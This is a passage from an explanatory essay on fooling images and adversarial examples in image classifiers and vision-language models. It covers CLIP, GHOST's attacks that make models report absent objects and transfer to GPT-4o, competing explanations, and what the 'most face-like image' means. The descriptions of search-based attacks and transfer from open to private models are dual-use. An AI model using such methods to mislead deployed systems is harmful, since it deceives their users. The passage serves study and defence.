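Freiberger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 random ImageNet labels. The gradient image outscored 99.92% of the genuine test photographs of those 25 things, and the evolutionary image outscored 97.92%. On the other 975 labels, which the search had never used, the gradient image beat 87.3% of the genuine photographs on average. They attribute this to labels with related meanings. In another test, images made to match half of the terms under "dog" or "musical instrument" scored nearly as well on most of the other half.

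Two newer networks of the same general type, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable. The most obvious practical risk is to image search, where one planted picture could rank first for many different queries. These images show that the highest-scoring picture may not contain what the caption describes, even when CLIP ranks genuine pictures correctly. They don't show that CLIP is "certain" in the way AlexNet was, because CLIP's score ranks pictures against each other and isn't a probability.

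### Do newer models accept such images?

Unlike AlexNet, vision-language models that reply in text can answer that a picture shows only noise. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4V was asked a question about an image as more and more random noise was added. Its answers were correct at first and then confused, and it finally declined to answer, describing the picture as mostly pixelated, multicoloured noise. Claude was less cautious when asked where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto was taken. As the blur increased, its answer changed from Kyoto, with a stated confidence of 90%, to Lake Como in Italy, with 75%. These are single examples from models that newer ones have replaced, and nobody had searched for an image that would mislead them.

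Chen and colleagues didn't need a search to make images that CLIP labelled "human". Besides shuffling the tiles of a face-like crop, they blurred crops heavily or scrambled them in a way that leaves no tile edges. When each label had a single description, both versions of CLIP labelled 84% to 98% of these images "human". With four descriptions per label, they labelled most of the blurred images "other".

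When shown patches of flat colour, Qwen2-VL described a person, LLaVA-1.5 a wall and SmolVLM a solid colour. Letting a model answer "nothing" therefore doesn't always stop it from describing a person who isn't there.

A deliberate search for misleading images works against some newer models, at least when the images look natural. *GHOST* (2025) describes a method that searches a model's internal representation of images for a point that makes the model report an absent object. An image generator then turns that point into a realistic picture, and human raters checked that the object was missing. The method succeeded more than 28% of the time, compared with about 1% for earlier methods that looked for misleading pictures in existing data. Images made to mislead one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, also led GPT-4o to report the missing object 66.5% of the time.

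GHOST's images are ordinary scenes with subtle misleading cues, so they are closer to adversarial perturbations than to the static and stripes of 2014. None of these three studies evolved unrecognisable images against a model that replies in text to see whether it would call them a face. The transfer to GPT-4o shows that keeping a model's weights private offers limited protection, because an attacker can search for images using an open model and then try them on a private one.

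## Why is a network confident about images unlike its training data?

Softmax makes a classifier divide 100% among its labels, so even television static must get some label. A digit network could still give each of the ten digits about 10%, but Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to produce static that one labelled with 99.99% confidence. If the nine other digits tie, the winning logit must be about 11.4 higher than the rest. Softmax alone doesn't explain why an input with no digit in it produces such a gap.

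Researchers have proposed several answers since 2014 but haven't settled on one. Most of these answers were meant to explain adversarial perturbations, so each needs a separate check of whether it also explains fooling images. None of the experiments below used a network with a "face" label.

### Many small effects add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that adversarial examples fool deep networks because the networks' scores behave too much like straight lines, so small effects from many pixels add up to a large change in the score. Earlier researchers had suspected that the scores were too erratic and jumped around between training examples.

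Suppose a score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Raise every pixel that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes raises the score, so the effects never cancel:

change in score = ε · m · n

Here *n* is the number of pixel values and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Let the average weight be 0.01 and let each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, move by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record:

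150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Nobody could see the change, but a rise of 5.9 in the logit for "face" would lift the probability of "face" from 1% to about 79% if the other logits stayed the same. The same change to a greyscale image of four pixels would move the "face" logit by less than 0.0002.

The effect on the score depends heavily on the direction of the changes. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down, the increases and decreases would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by about 0.015. This is why camera noise rarely has the same effect as a deliberate perturbation.

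A deep network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but engineers build it largely from units that behave linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried the shortcut on real networks. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. They applied it to handwritten digits, setting ε to a quarter of the pixel range, which leaves the digits readable. A maxout neural network then mislabelled 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A simple softmax classifier with no hidden layers mislabelled 99.9%.

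The researchers also applied their account to fooling images. A weighted sum keeps rising as its inputs become more extreme, so inputs far from the training data should get extreme scores. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to the digit network and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 50%. The network erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The simple softmax classifier erred on 59.8%, and a radial basis function network, whose scores fall with distance from stored examples, made no errors.

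That comparison supports the account, though the noise the networks labelled so confidently was odd. The researchers drew it from a bell curve centred on zero, so about two thirds of its values fell outside the 0-to-1 range of the digit images and could not have been shown on a screen.

Getting a *chosen* label was slightly harder. With a network trained on small colour photographs in ten categories, a single gradient step from random noise produced the intended label 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for "airplane" to 100% for "frog" and "truck". Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that breeding images for thousands of generations was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the stripes and motifs in Nguyen's images come from the search method. The contrast between the pixel and pattern encodings supports the conclusion about stripes and motifs.

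The account also helps explain why one image can fool several networks. Networks trained on the same data tend to have similar weights, so a change that raises a score in one often raises it in another. When the maxout network and the simple softmax classifier both mislabelled a perturbed digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

Real networks are less straight than the account assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes along the path from an image to its perturbed version. If the score were one straight line near the image, the image and its perturbed version would lie on the same straight piece. They were many pieces apart, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. This refutes the assumption of a single straight piece but weakens the broader idea less, since a score can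 bend many times and still climb steadily.

### Straight lines that never level off

Many image networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A network of ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a sum of the pixels with fixed weights, plus a constant.

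Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this implies for extreme inputs. Take almost any input *x* and multiply all its values by a factor *a*. Provided that no region gives two labels identical weights, there is some label *k* for which

p(k | a·x) → 1 as a → ∞

The proof follows the input along a ray that starts at zero and passes through *x*. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can't come back. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one and stay there. From that point on, each logit has the form *s*·*a* + *c*, with a slope *s* and a constant *c* for each label. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others keeps growing, and softmax turns that gap into near-certainty.

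Suppose there are two labels, with logits of 0.3*a* and 0.1*a*, where *a* is the scale of the input. At *a* = 1 the gap is 0.2, and softmax gives the leading label a probability of 55%. At *a* = 10 the probability is 88%. At *a* = 50 the logits are 15 and 5, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−10)), or 99.995%. Increasing *a* raises the probability by making the input's numbers larger, without making the input any more like a face.

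However, pixel values have a maximum. An image whose brightest value is half the maximum can only be scaled up by a factor of two, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. They measured how much they had to scale up random noise before a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers.

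When the researchers clipped the scaled values to the permitted range, each network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it leaves about 88% of the values at the maximum, which makes a mostly white picture with scattered specks. Scaling can therefore produce confident errors within the valid range, but the images are of a narrow kind, and the theorem doesn't guarantee such errors.

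A second experiment more closely resembles the fooling images. Hein and colleagues made blurred noise images with valid pixel values, then searched near each one for a version that the network would label with higher confidence, changing each value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average confidence in the top label.

| Training data | Ordinary test images | Noise | Noise after search |
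|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

The noise was equally meaningless before and after the search. Because it was unlike the training data, the network was more confident about it than it should have been, but only the search made the network nearly certain. The theorem doesn't account for that difference. It also doesn't cover networks with attention layers, which many newer image models use, because those layers don't divide into straight pieces.

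### Predictive patterns that people ignore

Neither account describes what a perturbation adds to a picture. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many perturbations contain real information about the label, in a form that people don't notice, rather than merely exploiting a flaw in one network.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst permitted small change to every image. A feature can be useful without being robust. Standard training rewards a network for using any feature that improves its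 answers, and a faint pattern in the pixels can improve them as much as a visible feature such as an animal's ears.

To test this, the researchers built a training set in which every image looks mislabelled to a person. They took a photograph, say of a dog, and picked another label at random, say "cat". They changed the photograph slightly until a standard network labelled it "cat", then stored it under that label, though a person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole collection and trained a new network on the result.

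The new network achieved good accuracy on unaltered photographs with correct labels, even though a person would say it had never seen a correctly labelled cat. Because the researchers had picked the labels at random, only the perturbations connected the pictures with their labels. The perturbations must have contained patterns that photographs of cats also contain, since the new network could not have learned anything about real cats from quirks of the first network.

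In a companion experiment, the researchers altered the training images to keep mainly the features used by a network that resists perturbations. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was accurate and also fairly resistant. When they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from the data. This is another reason perturbations transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar photographs can pick up the same faint patterns.

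It is less clear what those patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the label "feature", arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful patterns alone.

Ilyas and colleagues also concede that some perturbations work differently, citing a construction by Nakkiran that fools a network without using any pattern another network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. The relabelling experiment also used photographs with small changes. A fooling image might contain the same patterns at much greater strength, which would explain its score, but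 the experiment didn't test that.

### Parts and texture without arrangement

A person who sees the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin will call it a cat. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made such a picture by transferring the texture of one image onto the shape of another. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, labeled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, followed by "indri" (a lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. The network labeled a patch of elephant skin with no animal shape "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence.

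Texture is a good cue on ImageNet because, in photographs, elephant skin nearly always comes with an elephant. The same network design learned to rely on shape instead when it was trained on a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced by painting-like styles, so the preference for texture isn't built into the design.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, a network that works out how strongly each small patch of an image supports each label, then combines the results without regard to where the patches were. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among its top five for 87.6% of images. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet's accuracy.

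A network like this cannot score a face higher than a jumble of the same parts. Suppose a patch with an eye scores 8 points for "face" and every other patch scores 0. A portrait in which 4 of 100 patches show an eye averages 0.32 points per patch, while a sheet of eyes that fills 60 of 100 patches averages 4.8. Nguyen and colleagues' repeated motifs had suggested this sort of behaviour.

BagNet shows that a network can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, but not that ordinary networks do the same. Brendel and Bethge suspect that they largely do, and that better tuning explains most of their advantage over older methods that counted local features. The texture experiment also suggests that ordinary networks rely on local features. But this reliance can't easily explain why networks confidently label static, which has no recognisable parts or textures, or why a perturbation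 too faint to see can change a label.

For more recent models the evidence is indirect and mixed. In the test by Chen and colleagues, shuffling an image's tiles made LLaVA-1.5 much less likely to answer "human", but had no such effect on Qwen2-VL or CLIP. The test didn't set shape against texture, so it can't show how much the texture preference has faded.

### In many dimensions, an error is always nearby

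A picture with 150,528 values is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and distances in such spaces behave in unfamiliar ways. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres", studied this with a task without pictures. The data are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, which have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to decide which sphere a point is on.

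The researchers trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. They then searched for errors using gradient steps that never left the sphere. From a typical point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The experiment's closest equivalents to fooling images were points well beyond both spheres, at more than twice the inner radius, that the network confidently classified as belonging to the inner sphere.

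How can errors be so rare and so close? In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Suppose a network's errors all sit in one cap around the north pole, the shape that keeps them as far from other points as possible. To cover even 1% of the surface, the cap must reach almost to the equator, where most of the points are. Gilmer and colleagues turned this into a limit that holds for any model. If *p* is the accuracy on the inner sphere and *n* the number of dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

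Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an accuracy of 99% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to drop from 1% to less than two in a million. The networks they trained came close to the limit.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives related limits that hold for any shape of border between classes, first for spheres and then for images with bounded pixel values. If a class takes up enough of the space, nearly every point is close to it.

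The geometry doesn't make errors unavoidable, though. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose form suits the task, and with unlimited fresh data it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With a million training points, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but a search could still find some. When they started one network at a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss fell but errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because training minimizes average loss and rare errors add little to it.

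Photographs also aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the formula can't be applied to them directly. People see the same high-dimensional images but aren't fooled by the same perturbations, which suggests that the number of pixels alone can't be the cause.

### More features than neurons

According to a more recent proposal, the cause lies in how a network stores what it has learned. A network may need to represent thousands of features, such as fur, wheels or eyelashes, with only a few hundred neurons. If each feature is a direction in the space of neuron activity, a layer with 500 neurons can have at most 500 directions at right angles to each other. The layer can represent more features than that if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

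The drawback is interference, where activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it. A network can learn to ignore small amounts of interference. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker overcomes this by activating many overlapping features together. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "face" by 0.1, and a perturbation activates each of them by 0.1. Each contributes only 0.01 to "face", but together they contribute 2. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same addition over pixels. Here it happens over features inside the network, and it can recur at every layer. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) builds on the same idea.

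Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When they increased superposition by making the features rarer, the networks generally became easier to attack, apart from one dip in vulnerability. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition.

The evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody can count its true features, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds ResNet18's internal activity from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoder was more accurate on versions of ResNet18 that resist attacks, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, clean images activated about 126 features on average, and images perturbed over many steps activated about 351. Images perturbed in a single step activated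 only about 128, so not every kind of attack activates many more features there.

Gorton and Lewis say that they can't change superposition in a real network to see whether its errors change. They think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial perturbations, but their experiments support only the claim that it is one cause. They also didn't test unrecognisable images.

### How varied are the images that a network calls a cat?

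Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, start from the images themselves. For each label they consider the set of all possible images to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they begin with random noise, follow the gradient, and stop as soon as the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio:

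d = (sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the variances along three directions are all 1, the ratio is 3. If they are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is about 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one line.

For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. For a standard ImageNet network, whose input images have 150,528 values, it was more than 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the network classifies vastly more images as cats than a person would, and that every image is therefore close to one it would classify as a cat.

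CLIP gave similar results with captions. The researchers searched for images that scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom", about twice what real photographs usually score for a simple caption, and did the same for a string of random letters. Both searches found only images that looked like noise, and the two sets had about the same spread. Training on an enormous range of captioned web pictures evidently hadn't removed the problem.

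The figure of 3,060 mainly shows that an image the network confidently labels "cat" lies close to almost any noise image. The figure is a participation ratio, which measures how widely the sampled images are spread, and the sampling starts from noise that is already spread in every direction. In the strict sense, the set of images labeled "cat" with more than 90% confidence has all 3,072 dimensions for any network, because such an image normally stays above 90% after a sufficiently tiny change in any direction. A ratio near 3,072 doesn't mean that this set fills nearly the whole space. No image can have more than 90% confidence for two labels, so the sets for the ten labels must share the space.

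Across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that resisted perturbations better had lower ratios, and the search had to travel further from noise to reach a confident image in them. The most resistant network still had a ratio of about 250. The search produced recognisable animals only in the most resistant networks, and only for labels with low ratios, such as deer at 80 and horse at 140. The correlation between ratio and resistance doesn't establish that shrinking the set would by itself make a network resistant.

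### Which explanation fits which mistake?

Explaining why a network labels a wall socket as a face doesn't require the high-dimensional arguments, because the photograph is ordinary and nobody adjusted its pixels. A network could make this error by relying on local parts, if the holes look enough like eyes, but reliance on texture should usually prevent it because white plastic doesn't look like skin. Reliance on texture may be one reason a modern face detector finds so few faces in objects where people see them immediately, though nobody has tested this.

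Adversarial perturbations have the most explanations, and these are mostly compatible. Small effects add up across pixels, and perhaps across overlapping features inside the network. The relabelling experiment shows that many of the perturbations use patterns found in real photographs. High-dimensional geometry explains how a network that is almost always right can have an error close to nearly every image. Researchers don't know how much each factor contributes in a real network, because they can't yet remove one without affecting the others.

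A search for a fooling image doesn't have to stay near a photograph. If each of the 150,528 values may move by half its range instead of 1/255, the sum that gave 5.9 gives about 750. A real network's effective weights change long before the sum gets that large, but the search recomputes the gradient at each step, and a gap of 11.4 is enough for 99.99% confidence. This explains static better than it explains stripes and stitching, which fit the explanation based on local parts and texture. The theorem about ReLU networks fits fooling images least well, because it concerns inputs brighter than any pixel can be.

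## What does the most face-like image look like?

Fooling images come from searches for a high classifier score, which is only one way to define "the most face-like image". Other definitions lead to blank pictures, cartoons or ordinary portraits.

### Four definitions

The phrase can mean the image *x* with the highest face score *S*(*x*):

x* = the x that maximises S(x)

The score may come from a classifier or from the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator scores how likely a picture is to be a real photograph rather than one the generator made.

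A second meaning is the image with the highest density. A generative model trained on photographs of faces defines a density *p*(*x* | face), which is how probable it considers images near *x*:

x* = the x that maximises p(x | face)

A third meaning is the picture at the centre of a generator's input space. The generator *G* takes a list of numbers *z*, usually drawn from bell curves centred on zero, so the central picture is

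x = G(0)

Finally, the phrase can loosely mean a typical face, drawn at random from the pictures that the model considers faces:

x ~ p(x | face)

This gives a different picture every time, so strictly speaking it doesn't find a single most face-like image. The pictures are close to what people get when they ask an image generator for a face.

Bayes' rule connects the classifier's probability with the density:

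log p(x | face) = log p(x) + log p(face | x) − log p(face)

A classifier supplies only *p*(face | *x*), so a search guided by it alone ignores *p*(*x*), which is how common images like *x* are.

### A perfect classifier may have no best face

Suppose a single number *x* described each picture. Faces follow a bell curve around +1 and non-faces follow one around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. The height of a bell curve centred on *m* is proportional to e^(−(x−m)²/2). Dividing the face curve by the non-face curve and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds of "face":

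log-odds(x) = (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x

No classifier could do better on this task, so what follows isn't due to training errors. At *x* = 1, where faces are most common, the log-odds are 2 and the probability of "face" is 88%. At *x* = 10, the log-odds are 20 and the probability is within about two in a billion of 100%. Yet the density of faces at *x* = 10 is only e^(−81/2), or about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸, times its peak. Non-faces are about 485 million times rarer than faces there, and the classifier's output depends only on the ratio of the two densities.

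The score has no maximum because 2*x* keeps increasing with *x*, so a search for the highest score stops only at a limit on the values *x* can take. In the same way, the search for the highest four-pixel cat score ended with pixel values of 0 and 255.

The example depends on the two curves having the same width, so it proves only that a perfect classifier *can* lack a face-like maximum. If non-faces had a standard deviation of 2, the log-odds would peak at *x* = 5/3, where the probability of a face would be about 80%, and plenty of ordinary faces lie near that point. Real non-faces are far more varied than real faces, so an ideal classifier trained against every possible kind of image might well have a face-like maximum. Engineers, however, train real classifiers on a much narrower selection of images.

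A search can also combine the two quantities. With equal widths, maximising log *p*(*x* | face) plus *k* times the log-odds leads to

x = 1 + 2k

With *k* = 0, the search stops at the peak of the face curve. With *k* = 1, it stops at 3, among unusual faces, and with *k* = 4.5 it reaches 10. Many methods for making recognisable pictures from a score add a substitute for the density term.

### The most probable input never turns up

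Many face generators take 512 random numbers as input, each drawn from a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable single input is all zeros, with a density about 10¹¹¹ times that of a typical input.

A program that draws inputs at random will still almost never draw one close to zero. The squared length of an input is the sum of 512 squared numbers, each averaging 1, so the typical length is √512, or about 22.6. The chance of drawing an input half that length or shorter is below one in 10⁷⁰, because the region near zero has too little volume for its high probability density to make up for it.

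The centre of the input space needn't produce the densest image either, because a generator stretches some parts of the space and squeezes others. Take the one-dimensional generator *G*(*z*) = e^*z*, where *z* follows a standard normal distribution. The centre, *z* = 0, gives an output of 1. The density of the outputs is highest at about 0.37 and their average is about 1.65, so any of these three values could be called the "middle" output.

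### Climbing a face score

The best-known early search of this kind did end in a face. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections to reconstruct unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then tested single neurons as face detectors on 37,000 pictures. The best neuron classified 81.7% of them correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face" and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters.

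To find this neuron's favourite image, they maximised its output *f*(*x*) under a constraint:

maximise f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = 1

The constraint fixes the overall strength of the picture, so the search can't succeed just by making the pixel values larger. Le and colleagues concluded that the neuron had learned the concept of a face, based on this result and the 48 test pictures that activated it most. Nguyen and colleagues got mostly unrecognisable images from a similar search on AlexNet. The two experiments used different networks, training and constraints, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

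An optimised image can also score higher than a photograph of a face. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes using a model that predicts human brain activity to search for an image that would maximise the predicted response of the fusiform face area, a patch of the brain that responds strongly to faces. The resulting image raised the predicted response about four times as high as a portrait photograph did. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The comparison used only one photograph and one line drawing, but the result resembles the bell-curve example, in which *x* = 10 scores higher than every face one would ever meet.

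DeepDream, the best-known program of this type, applies activation maximisation to a whole layer of a network instead of a single score, as TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial explains. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced the method at Google in *Inceptionism*. TechWell's *Take a Look* (2015) reports that lower layers tend to produce strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers can produce whole objects. Generated images of dumbbells included an attached arm, presumably because the training photographs often showed someone holding the dumbbell.

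An unconstrained search tends to fill a picture with fine, repetitive patterns that people can barely make out. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, developed ways to produce clearer pictures of what parts of a network respond to. Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* quotes them as saying that a useful picture needs "some kind of prior, regularizer, or constraint". These all favour natural-looking images, so the resulting picture depends both on the network and on what the researchers added to the search.

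The strictest constraint is to allow only pictures that a generator can draw. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) did this by changing the generator's input instead of the pixels. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) applied the idea to a classifier trained on photographs of celebrities, using StyleGAN2, a GAN that draws faces:

maximise F(G(w)) − λ‖w − ŵ‖²

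Here *F* is the activity of part of the classifier, *w* is the generator's internal code for a picture, and the penalty keeps *w* near a reference code *ŵ*. The results are faces because StyleGAN2 was trained to draw only faces. The method can find the faces that activate the classifier most, but it can't determine whether some other pattern would activate it more.

### Starting near real photographs

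Robust classifiers, which engineers train to resist adversarial perturbations, give much more recognisable results without a generator. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, fitted a many-dimensional bell curve to the photographs of each label and drew a starting image *x*₀ from it. They then searched nearby for the image that gave the classifier the lowest error, *L*, on that label:

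x = the x′ that minimises L(x′, label), with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The search produced varied, recognisable pictures for many ImageNet labels, although the classifier was only 45% accurate. The pictures scored 259.0 on the Inception Score, which is higher when another network labels each picture confidently and the set covers many labels. Pictures from BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, scored 233.1, and real training photographs scored 331.9.

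A second measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, reversed the ranking. It compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. BigGAN scored 7.4 and the robust classifier's pictures scored 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the conflict to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which tend to affect other networks too, including the one that computes the Inception Score. Optimizing the pictures to raise the robust classifier's score had apparently also raised their Inception Score by more than their quality justified.

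The pictures also depend partly on the search's limits. The search started from a rough summary of real photographs and couldn't go further than ε from there, so the experiment doesn't show what the classifier's highest-scoring image would be without those limits. A robust classifier can also rely on the wrong part of a picture. The researchers had this problem with one type of robust classifier for horses and zebras, which seems to have relied on backgrounds.

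### Any picture allowed, but some easier to reach

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, made recognisable pictures with ordinary CLIP models. They used neither a robust classifier nor a generator. Instead, they built the picture from many layers at different resolutions, from a single coloured pixel to a grid of 224 by 224:

x = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all layers P_r, each enlarged to 224 × 224)

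The tanh function keeps pixel values within the valid range. At each step the program adjusts all the layers together to raise the CLIP score. It also shifts the picture at random by up to 56 pixels and adds noise, so a pattern that scores well only at one exact position adds little to the score.

The search can still produce any picture, because the finest layer has a separate value for every pixel, but the layers make some changes easier than others. One change to the coarsest layer alters all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient adds up the effects of all of them. These effects reinforce each other when the whole picture should become brighter, and largely cancel when half of the pixels should become brighter and half darker. Broad changes therefore happen quickly, and the search gets less of its score from fine noise.

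Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Changing pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, the noise and two more CLIP models gave the images some structure, and adding the layers produced coherent pictures. Their captions included a volcanic eruption in Iceland and Cambridge on a winter night. They judged the pictures mostly by eye. They also found that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

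The layers contain no information about volcanoes, so the volcano must come from CLIP. This is good evidence that an ordinary scorer can contain much more knowledge of what things look like than its fooling images suggest, but not that the recognisable picture scores highest. Recognisable pictures and fooling images can both match a caption well, and which kind a search finds depends on the route it takes.

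The researchers also had to lower the score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because otherwise CLIP's score could lead the search to put the caption's content into the picture as text. The image with the highest CLIP score for a volcano may partly consist of the written word "volcano".

### What does a face discriminator prefer?

A discriminator trained on faces might seem better suited to the task, since it has learned from the generator's failures. But its job is to separate real photographs from generated ones, and an ideal discriminator's score would be

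S(x) = log p_real(x) − log p_generated(x)

If the generator were perfect, the two densities would be equal and every picture would score zero. With an imperfect generator, the score is highest where real photographs most outnumber generated ones. A real photograph with an unusual feature that the generator rarely produces could score higher than an ordinary face.

A single query of a preprint archive found no published image made by maximising a face discriminator's score, though someone may well have made one.

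The closest result found is for the opposite goal, making faces look fake. In *Amplifying The Uncanny*, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2020) took a StyleGAN that generated realistic faces, froze its discriminator, and retrained the generator to make images that the discriminator would score as fake. After 500 rounds, the faces had turned red, with blue around misaligned eyes. After 2,000 rounds, the generator produced essentially the same image whatever its input, a crude caricature with barely recognisable human features.

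Freezing the network earlier in training produced muddy, washed-out pictures, while freezing it later produced rectangular noses and mouths. Broad and colleagues attribute the variation to the unusual way GANs train, in which the discriminator's targets keep moving. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) notes that an image that maximises one neuron need not be of high quality, but that in normal GAN training the discriminator keeps learning to reject unrealistic images. Freezing the discriminator stops this learning. The artworks show images that one discriminator scores very low, and whether its highest-scoring images look equally strange is unknown.

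In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) ran the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a later version of the same system, on the Flickr face photographs used to train it. The 100 highest-scoring photographs were mostly bright, with light-skinned faces, and many showed pink hair. Raters labelled 74% of these faces white and none Black. The 100 lowest-scoring photographs were all dark, and Black people were the largest racial group in them.

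The score rose steadily with brightness, even though very bright photographs, like pink hair, were uncommon in the training data. So the discriminator wasn't just giving high scores to the most common kinds of picture. Grissom and colleagues call its preference for certain colours pathological. Another possible explanation, based on the formula above, is that the generator drew pink hair even more rarely than it appeared in photographs, which would make pink hair a sign of a real photograph. The researchers didn't test this, and it wouldn't make the racial differences any less of a problem, since the generator learns from these scores.

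They then scored new photographs from a web search, for which raters had labelled perceived race and hair length. White men with short hair scored highest. Long hair lowered the scores of men, most of all Black men, and also of Black women. The study covers one trained discriminator and ranks only existing pictures, so a search over pixels could find a quite different image that scores higher.

### The densest images are too simple

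A search for the highest density would reject the face at *x* = 10, but it has a different problem with real images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, studied this kind of search in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, such a model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, usually adding a little fresh randomness at each one. The researchers ran this process normally up to a chosen point and then stopped adding randomness. Leaving it out pushes the picture towards higher density.

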